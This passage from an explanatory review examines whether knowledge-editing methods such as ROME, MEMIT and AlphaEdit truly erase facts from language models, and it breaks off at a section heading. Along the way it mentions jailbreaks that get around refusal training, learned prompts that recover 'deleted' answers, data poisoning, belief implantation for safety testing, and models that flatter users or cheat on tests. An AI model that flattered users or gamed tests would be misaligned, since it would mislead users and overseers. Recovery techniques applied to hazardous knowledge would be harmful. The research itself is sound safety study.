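# Can knowledge editing remove harmful knowledge and unwanted behaviour from language models?

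## What knowledge editing is, and what would count as removal

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques that change how a trained language model treats one chosen fact, without retraining the model from scratch. Researchers developed it partly to correct outdated facts and partly to find out where a model stores what it has learned. Others have since wanted to use it to remove things from a model, such as a private address, knowledge useful for building weapons, a false belief or an unwanted behaviour. It isn't obvious that the techniques can remove anything, because they work by inserting a new answer.

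*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a set of 21,919 test edits, one of which concerns the French film actress Danielle Darrieux. Given the words "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the unedited model continues with "French" and the edited model with "English". The new answer is deliberately false because the unedited model gives false answers low probability, so if one appears after the edit, the edit must have produced it. But if a developer had promised to delete "French", the answer "English" would not be enough to show that it was gone.

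### What happens inside a language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training has adjusted and that stay the same from one question to the next. GPT-J, a 2021 model common in editing research, has about six billion weights.

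On the way from input to output, the text passes through a stack of layers. At every layer each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token at that point and exists only while the model is running. Two components change it. Attention carries information between tokens, so that the hidden state at "is" can come to reflect "Darrieux" just before it. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), processes each token's hidden state on its own. In the equations that Meng and colleagues give, each layer performs a sum:

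hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The next-token probabilities come from the last token's hidden state at the final layer.

Because the model adds these contributions together, an edit may not delete the original answer. An altered MLP can contribute so much "English" that the model outputs "English", while other parts of the model still contribute "French". *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) reports roughly this in edited models. When the hidden states of middle layers were decoded, a "deleted" answer often ranked among the most probable tokens, though it no longer did by the final layer.

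Finetuning trains a model further on a smaller collection of text and can slightly change a large number of weights. Locate-then-edit methods are more targeted. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced, picks one MLP layer and calculates a small change to its weights. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to protect unrelated knowledge.

### How researchers score an edit

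Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French). An edit replaces the object. The CounterFact dataset provides prompts used to calculate three scores.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when "English" has become more probable than "French", while some later work, such as *ALOE* (2026), requires the answer to match exactly. The paraphrase score applies the same comparison to rewordings of the question, such as "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of", which is in the Darrieux record that *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reprints. Locality is the extent to which an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. CounterFact tests it on neighbours, people for whom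 the old answer is true, so "Michel Rocard is a native speaker of" should still yield "French".

By these measures ROME did very well. Across 2,000 edits to GPT-J, it reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% on paraphrases. The edited model still favoured the right answer on 78.9% of neighbour prompts, compared with 83.0% for the unedited model. Results on newer models are worse. ROME scored 0.20 or lower in *ALOE*'s tests on Qwen3-8B, which measured locality as the stability of the model's exact output.

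Even perfect scores would leave a lot unmeasured. Efficacy, as Meng and colleagues define it, compares the probabilities of two answers to one prompt, so a model that gives "English" 31% and "French" 30% passes. The paraphrase score covers about two rewordings per record and doesn't test what the fact implies. *SWEA* (2024) prints what several edited versions of GPT-J wrote about Darrieux's birthplace. The MEMIT version put it in London, while the version edited with GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory and leaves the original weights unchanged, put it in France. It isn't clear which is right, since a native English speaker can be born in France.

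Locality has drawn the most criticism. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, placed the edited statement about Darrieux before a neighbour prompt about Montesquieu's native language, and did the same across the dataset. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 33% and 54% for edited GPT-J models, depending on the method. The added statement itself explains some of that fall, because the unedited model also dropped from 83% to 63%.

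Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object to the reference answers. They took 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, another common test set, and found that Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the reference on only about a third of them before any editing. A score based on such questions is a poor measure of what an edit changed. None of the three scores, in any version, involves a search for the old answer.

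### Editing, unlearning and refusal

Editing makes the model give a new answer to a question. Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge or a behaviour, usually without replacing it. One common method lowers the probability of text about the target. Refusal training teaches the model to decline to answer, but leaves the knowledge in place. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a version in which developers finetune the model on questions paired with replies such as "I cannot provide information on that."

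A model that refuses to give out information may still contain it, as Patil and colleagues point out. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, add that jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a refusal) work against such a model. Filtering the training data and retraining from scratch is too expensive to be a routine remedy. Patil and colleagues therefore argue for changing the weights directly. In principle, this should protect a secret even from someone who has a copy of the model.

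Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified set of training data, so that the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without that data. By this standard the Darrieux edit isn't unlearning, because a model trained without any pages about Darrieux would not be particularly likely to answer "English".

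Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how well model editing works for unlearning. They used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that includes a reference model trained on everything except the authors to be forgotten. When they used ROME to replace each answer about those authors with the word "dummy", the edited model came statistically close to the reference on them. But the edit also greatly reduced the model's general usefulness, which scored 0.153, against 0.614 for the reference.

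The best compromise in the comparison, with a score of 0.473, came from a method called IKE with incorrect answers as targets. IKE puts worked examples in front of the question without changing the weights, so the "forgetting" it produces leaves every stored fact in place.

### Five claims about removal

People who report that a model has forgotten something may mean any of five things.

| Claim | What it would mean in an example | Kind of test |
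|---|---|---|
| The stated answer changed | The edited Darrieux prompt yields "English" | Ask the edited question |
| Ordinary prompts no longer bring out the old answer | Rewordings and follow-up questions don't yield "French" either | Ask in many ways and sample several replies |
| The weights no longer hold the old answer | The model keeps no record that the answer was "French" | Read hidden states, search for unusual prompts, retrain on other facts |
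| The model believes the replacement | The model relies on "English" in tasks that never raise the question, and keeps to it under challenge | Indirect tasks, argument, comparison of hidden states with those for true statements |
| A behaviour or capability is gone | The model can no longer work out a stranger's mother tongue from a biography | New tasks that need the capability |

Suppression leaves the old knowledge in the model but stops ordinary questions from bringing it out. Erasure removes the knowledge from the weights, so that no prompt, reading of hidden states or training on other facts can recover it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, presents suppression as the pragmatic choice because true removal is hard to guarantee and often means changing all of a model's weights.

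Deeb and Roger define erasure exactly, using a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Suppose one model is trained in a world where the answer is 1948 and another in a world where it is 1949, and the same removal procedure is run on both. If the removal is complete, the resulting weights should not reveal which answer was true in the model's world. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the removal procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

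Under this definition, the Darrieux example is a weak test because the name sounds French. A model with no record of the actress could still guess "French", so the old answer might come back even after a successful deletion. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and a careful test needs such facts.

Nobody can rerun a model's history to apply the definition directly, so researchers test for traces of the old knowledge. Recovering the old answer shows that the model still held it, provided the answer was unguessable and the test didn't supply it, but failing to recover it may only mean that the test was weak. To avoid supplying the answer, Deeb and Roger finetune the treated model on some of the removed facts and then ask it about others, the held-out facts, which the finetuning data never mentioned.

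In practice, an edit can satisfy some of the five claims without satisfying the others. Patil and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-J answer "dummy" to questions it had previously answered correctly. The edits took effect, but rewording the question brought out the old answer 29% of the time within twenty attempts. Even if the edits had withstood rewording, that would not have shown that the old answers were removed. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) started from edits with efficacy between 0.85 and 0.97. They recovered about 80% of held-out old answers by placing a learned input before the question, without changing the weights.

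Whether an edit changes what a model believes is another question, though it is disputed whether the word "belief" applies to models at all. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It then tested the edited models on tasks where the claim mattered but didn't come up directly, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models edited with AlphaEdit failed to apply the claims in these tasks. Models edited with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on many machine-written documents that treat the claim as true, often did apply them.

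It had limits, though. One model that had learned in this way that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. It probably needed some knowledge of the correct law to do that, so acting on a replacement doesn't show that the original is gone. Deletion doesn't require a believable replacement, so the replacement can be a word like "dummy".

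Capabilities are even less tied to any single answer. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that improved at mathematics by training on another company's reasoning traces without permission, and must now unlearn them. The model could refuse to reproduce any of the copied solutions and still keep all the skill it gained from them. A fair test would set new problems and compare the results with those of a model that never saw the traces. Poisoned training data raises a similar problem, because an attacker plants it to induce a behaviour rather than teach a fact. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), cited by Yoon and colleagues, found that existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the induced behaviour.

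How much a developer has to show depends on the reason for the edit. Patil and colleagues take a strict view of private data, under which a phone number that appears among ten candidates isn't private. The need to erase hazardous knowledge is greatest in an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, inspect and retrain, because suppression there may last only until someone tries to undo it. A company that offers a model only through its own interface may not need to show as much, and Yoon and colleagues accept that non-disclosure is often enough when the only aim is to control outputs.

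Some safety researchers want to change a model's beliefs, for example to make it believe it has an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it takes it. For this purpose, the replacement has to be convincing, and traces of the old fact matter only if they reveal the deception. Knowledge editing is least suited to unwanted behaviour, because flattering users or cheating on a test isn't a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, so it's unclear what an edit would replace.

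## How an edit writes a new answer into the weights

An edit can swap one answer for another when a question has a single answer, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, which isn't the case for a behaviour like flattery. Locate-then-edit methods make this swap by solving a small linear algebra problem. The simplest is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on it.

All three change the same kind of weight matrix, the second of the two in an MLP layer. The first matrix expands a token's hidden state into a longer list of numbers, and the second, W, compresses that list into the output that the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table that takes a key, k, representing the subject of the sentence, and returns a value, v, containing what the model has learned about that subject. The lookup is a multiplication, v = Wk, and an edit changes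 W so that Darrieux's key returns a different value.

### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed ROME in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers, so they needed a way to choose which layer to edit. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save every hidden state.
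2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

If one restored state brings "Seattle" back, that state carried information about the fact. The measure is a subtraction:

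indirect effect = P("Seattle") with one state restored − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt, had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The new finding was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring the single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP outputs but only 1.6 for attention outputs.

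Meng and colleagues inferred that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. ROME therefore edits a middle MLP layer, layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The pattern they found is an average, and individual facts can depart from it. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

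### Computing the change

After a layer is chosen, ROME needs a key and a value for the new fact, written k* and v*. To get k*, the researchers run the model on "Danielle Darrieux" preceded by various short random texts, record the input to W at the last token of the name, and average the results. The averaged key represents Darrieux in general rather than in one particular sentence. It contains nothing specific to languages, so the edit changes this layer's output whenever the name comes up, whatever the question.

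To get v*, they replace W's output at "Darrieux" with a trial vector z and hold all the weights fixed. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces an error score, then improves z for at most 20 steps. Leaving out the averaging over random openings, the score is:

loss(z) = −log P("English" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is") + drift(z)

The first term shrinks as "English" becomes more probable. The second term measures how far the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" have moved from those of the unedited model. It is meant to keep the model describing Darrieux as an actress, but this kind of safeguard doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game "for years as a standard for Microsoft Office".

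The last step changes W so that it maps k* to v*. Many matrices would do this, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs everything else. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys from ordinary text, and V the matrix of their current values. ROME minimises ‖W'K − V‖², the total squared error on those keys, subject to W'k* = v*. The problem has an exact solution:

W' = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

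The symbols mean the following:

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- Wk* is what the layer currently returns for Darrieux, so v* − Wk* is the gap between the current value and the new one.
- C = KKᵀ is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their average). It records which components of a key tend to be large together in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys that they collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
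- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix, and a row times a column gives a single number.

Multiplying W' by k* shows that the formula works. The row and the denominator cancel, which leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same gap multiplied by a number:

s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

An edit therefore adds some multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output for every key. The multiple is 1 for Darrieux's key and should be near 0 for keys that have little in common with it. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the multiple small along directions that are common in ordinary text. The edit is called "rank-one" because the whole change is one column times one row. An edit takes about two seconds on GPT-2 XL.

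Because the formula divides by a number that depends on the key, a single unlucky edit can badly damage a model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) reproduced a known case in which the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. When they edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the denominator and the size of the weight change both fell outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. An edit to Sri Lanka, which is more than one token, did not cause this damage, nor did an edit to Germany in the middle of a prompt.

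### A worked example with a two-by-two matrix

A toy example shows what the formula changes and what it leaves unchanged. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, a score for "French" and a score for "English", and the model gives the answer with the higher score. Let W have top row (1, 1) and bottom row (0, 0), so that every cue with positive entries yields "French". The edited question has the key k* = (1, 0), and the value we want is v* = (0, 1). For simplicity, let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula.

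The layer currently returns Wk* = (1, 0), so the gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) gives a change with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives W', with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Cue | Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | English |
| Near paraphrase | (0.8, 0.6) | (1.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | English |
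| Further paraphrase | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | French |
| Unrelated cue | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | French |

This toy edit follows ROME's formula, but a real W has millions of entries, and many later layers process its output before an answer appears. The edit replaced the first column of W, which the edited question uses, and left the second column unchanged. The second column still produces "French", and the more distant paraphrase uses it enough to bring back the old answer.

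The arithmetic is the same either way, but whether this counts as a failure depends on what the cue (0, 1) stands for. If it stands for Michel Rocard, a native French speaker, "French" is correct and the edit has good locality. If it stands for another way of reaching what the model knows about Darrieux, the old fact has survived the edit.

### Many facts at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and it works poorly when repeated thousands of times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-J 10,000 times in a row, and the model then gave the intended answer to only 21.0% of the edited questions. When they inserted the same facts with their own method, MEMIT, the figure was 96.7%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%.

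MEMIT differs from ROME in two ways. It solves for all the new facts together, and it gives up the demand that each key map exactly to its value. It minimises the combined squared error on old and new keys, which gives the change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new facts side by side, and R holds the gap between the wanted and current values for each fact. C₀ is the covariance of ordinary keys, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect existing associations. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity, this formula would move the output for the edited question only halfway to the new answer, giving (0.5, 0.5), a tie between the two languages.

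The other difference is that MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that the subject's last token should have at layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting at layer 3, which supplies a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys before editing each layer because every edit affects the layers above. Spreading the edit this way should do less damage than making one large change.

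AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, changes how the method protects old knowledge. MEMIT trades errors on old keys against errors on new ones. AlphaEdit allows only changes that have no effect on the old keys at all. If K₀ is a matrix of keys to preserve, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, the method looks for directions at right angles to all of them, known as the null space. It builds a matrix P that strips everything else out of a proposed change Δ. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, it follows that

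(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns exactly what it did before for every preserved key. With so many keys, hardly any direction is exactly free. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. In practice the equation holds approximately.

The toy matrix shows how this protection can stop an edit from carrying over to paraphrases. Suppose the cue (0.6, 0.8) belongs to a different fact that we want to keep. ROME's edit shifted its output from (1.4, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). A change with top row (−1, 0.75) and bottom row (1, −0.75) also turns the edited question's answer into "English", and it leaves the output for (0.6, 0.8) at (1.4, 0). But the near paraphrase (0.8, 0.6) now yields (1.05, 0.35), which is "French" again. The toy matrix has only two dimensions, which leaves very little room to protect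 the other fact and also change the paraphrase, while a real layer has thousands.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Locality on CounterFact still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so protecting the sampled keys did not protect every neighbouring fact. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced these scores, but efficacy was only 45% on Gemma 2 2B, and performance on the original models had collapsed by 5,000 edits.

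### What the objective leaves out

Each term in these calculations either raises the probability of the new answer or limits changes to something else. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one "preservation-memorization" objective. ROME meets it with an exact constraint, and MEMIT with a least-squares compromise. No term measures how strongly the rest of the model still supports the old answer.

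Making "English" more probable makes "French" less probable after the same prompt, because the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one. But an edit can get a perfect efficacy score just by making "English" more probable than "French", without removing "French".

The protective part of the objective may even hinder removal. C summarises keys from ordinary text without separating those that lead to unrelated facts from those that lead to the old answer by another route, so minimising disturbance preserves both. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store facts, and the objective suits that purpose. A developer who wants to delete a fact needs a different objective, and some later methods lower the probability of the old answer directly.

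Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, criticise the objective for a different reason, using Darrieux as their example. The objective specifies when the model should output "English" but not when it shouldn't. The calculation also centres on the hidden state at "Darrieux", so an edit might tie the name directly to the new answer and make little use of the other words in the question. They compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an input flips a classifier's output.

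Editing follows the same recipe in newer model designs. Some recent models look up stored vectors for short sequences of tokens and feed them into the layers. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits those vectors and leaves the rest of the model alone. It finds the change that makes the model predict the new answer, then solves for new vectors that produce that change, with heavier penalties for altering vectors that many other texts use. This objective doesn't include the old answer either. Efficacy on CounterFact was 99.5%.

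One case study suggests that an inserted answer takes a different path through the model from the original answer. Benz and colleagues decoded GPT-2 XL's hidden states layer by layer after the words "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, the first token related to South Africa to reach the ten most likely was "Cape", at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely token at layer 24. If the edit had only replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same layer as the old one. This is a single fact in a small, old model, but the result is consistent with the edit adding a strong new signal and leaving the original recall process in place.

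### Do edits work because they hit the right layer?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. Averaged over many facts, edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best at layer 18, close to where the tracing effects of MLP layers peaked. If edits worked by overwriting a fact where it was stored, a good edit would be some evidence that the old fact was gone.

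Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine layers. Many of the facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers that ROME and MEMIT don't usually edit, such as layers 16 to 20. If location mattered, edits to each fact should have worked better at the layers where that fact had a strong tracing effect.

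Tracing effects barely predicted whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues then tried four other versions of the task and three other editing methods. Tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance. One version of the task is especially relevant to removal, because it lowered the probability of the true answer without inserting a false one. Knowing where tracing located the fact didn't help there either.

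The statistic needs some care because ROME averaged above 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation to explain within most layers. This still doesn't support the original assumption, because if an edit works at nearly any layer, its success at one layer is very weak evidence of what was stored there before. The conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects.

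Later evidence is mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL moved between 12, 16 and 20 as the prompt's wording changed, although this comes from a handful of examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had faded.

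Facts could still have a location in the model, and causal tracing still shows where information about a fact is present while the model is running, because it restores hidden states. Hase and colleagues argue that where best to intervene is a different question. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

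The results do give reason to doubt that a successful edit overwrites the original fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a way this could happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The input to W is longer than its output, so W maps many directions in the input to zero. The input's component along such a direction may still differ reliably between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, even though the difference normally has no effect on the answer. A rank-one change to W can connect that difference to an output that does affect the answer, which opens what they call a dormant pathway.

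Makelov and colleagues tested the idea in GPT-2 XL by copying activity inside an MLP layer from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Eiffel Tower. Copying a single, specially chosen direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Copying all of the layer's activity, which includes that direction, had a negligible effect, so the city probably didn't come from that layer. They also showed that ROME's edits in a wide range of middle layers are approximately equivalent to interventions on a single direction. This shows that an edit can work without the fact being in the edited layer, but not that every edit works this way.

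This difference matters when the goal is to remove a fact. Suppose tracing points to layers 16 to 20 of GPT-J, but a ROME edit at layer 6 changes the answer. The edit leaves the weights in layers 16 to 20 unchanged, so anything they stored about the old answer is still there.

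## Checking whether the change reaches rephrasings, negations and consequences

The tests that are easiest to run on an edited model need only questions and answers. If the edit replaced the fact, the change should appear wherever the fact matters, including in rephrasings, negations and conclusions that follow from it. The table lists six such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest, each with an item for the Darrieux edit. Most of the items are illustrations, not entries in a published dataset.

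| Test | Item | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Which language did Danielle Darrieux grow up speaking?" | English |
| Free-form generation | The edited question, with the model writing until it stops by itself | English, and nothing afterwards that contradicts it |
| True/false judgement | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." | True |
| Negation | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" | Anything except English |
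| Logical consequence | "Did Danielle Darrieux have to learn English as a foreign language?" | No |
| Chain of two facts | "Is Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue a Romance or a Germanic language?" | Germanic |

### Rephrasings and free-form answers

ROME scored 99.1% on paraphrases in GPT-J, but the test counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one. Scores are much lower when the model has to write the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used ROME on Llama 3 8B, and the model gave the new answer to 87.7% of edited CounterFact questions but only 49.1% of paraphrases.

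Asking in another language is a harder kind of rephrasing. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited Baichuan, a bilingual Chinese and English model, in one language and questioned it in the other. Accuracy stayed low. Their explanation is that an edit carries over to another question only if the two answers depend on the same weights in similar ways. For any question and answer, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more probable. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two such directions:

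GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

A GradSim value near 1 means that a small change favouring one answer also favours the other, and a value near 0 means that it barely affects the other. Between languages, the values were mostly near 0. Across related facts in one language, GradSim correlated with how well an edit carried over, with correlations as high as 0.85 in some settings, though Qin and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. If the pattern holds for Darrieux, the model could still answer "French" when asked the same question in French, using weights that the English edit hardly changed.

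Yang and colleagues also looked at why published scores had been so high. Under a common practice called teacher forcing, the scoring program feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The program also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Real users have no correct answer to supply, so Yang and colleagues let the model write until it stopped and had another model grade the result. On questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong before editing, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

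In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% when the program cut off the output and 47.8% when it didn't. Edited models often gave the right answer and then added an error. One correctly dated April Fools' Day to April 1st, then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate fell to 0.1% on each of the three models tested.

A reply that goes back to the old answer suggests that the old fact survived the edit, whereas rambling and repetition suggest only that the edit was clumsy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, looked for replies that state the new fact and then deny it, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then corrects this to Paris. With five editing methods on Llama 3.1 8B, between 4.1% and 29.3% of edits failed in this way on direct questions. When they added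 questions that named both answers and asked the model to say more about the subject, up to 47.3% of edits failed on at least one of the two kinds of question.

As a control, Li and colleagues forced unedited models to begin a reply with the new fact. Qwen2.5 7B went on to contradict it 95.6% of the time. They take this as proof that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. That seems too strong, because an unedited model still has the old fact and would be expected to contradict the new one. The figure is more useful as a baseline for models from which nothing has been removed. The edited Llama models reverted far less often, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. But when a model reverts after a direct question, which doesn't mention Paris, it has very probably kept the old answer.

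### Judging a statement and choosing between answers

A model can pass all the tests above by producing the word "English" whenever Darrieux comes up. Liu and colleagues suspect that edits do little more than tie a name to an answer, so in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* they designed tests that a model shouldn't be able to pass with such a link alone. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, in batches of 100.

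In one test, the model reads the new fact as a statement and replies only "True" or "False". On MultiCounterFact, a CounterFact dataset for editing many facts, Qwen edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but answered "True" to the new statement only 37.3% of the time. Llama did better, with 98.2% and 64.6% using MEMIT, and 95.6% and 76.5% using AlphaEdit.

The scoring probably makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model labelled true both before and after the edit but kept those that changed from true to false. There was also no drop in four of the 36 combinations of method and dataset on Qwen, where the true/false score was the higher of the two, but the edit had worked poorly in all four. A developer who wants to remove a fact would also need to test the old statement. If the model still labels "The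 mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French" as true, it has kept the old answer, even if it also labels the new one as true.

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama 3 8B Instruct on 1,000 questions from ZsRE, separately using AlphaEdit, RLEdit (which learns to make edits through reinforcement learning) and UltraEdit (which needs no training). They then asked each question as multiple choice, offering the model's original answer and the new one, and in one version also an "uncertain" option. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it from the list.

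Gu and colleagues edited the model's answers to the same questions three times, first inserting the correct answers, then replacing them with false ones, and finally restoring the correct ones. The table shows how often the model favoured the answer targeted by the latest edit.

| Model | Writes the new answer, round 1 | Chooses it, round 1 | Chooses it, round 2 | Chooses it, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
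| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit fit the description of surface compliance, because they often wrote the new answer but chose it hardly more often than the unedited model did. AlphaEdit did equally well on both measures, so it doesn't fit that description. But it did more damage elsewhere, and the edited model's scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as edits accumulated.

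AlphaEdit's success was also easy to undo. When Gu and colleagues added passages that the unedited model had written to support its original answer, the edited model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model given the same kind of passage. The edit therefore fails when the added text supports the old answer, but because that text promotes the old answer, the result can't show that the weights still hold it.

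The third round repeated the edits of the first, so the scores should have matched if each edit had cleanly replaced the one before. AlphaEdit scored 56.8% in the third round, compared with 79.4% in the first. Gu and colleagues conclude that conflicting edits leave a residue in the model that makes later changes harder. The drop could also come from the general damage AlphaEdit does to a model as edits accumulate. Replacing the second round with edits to unrelated questions would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiments were also limited to a single dataset and models of up to eight billion parameters.

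### Negation and the missing control

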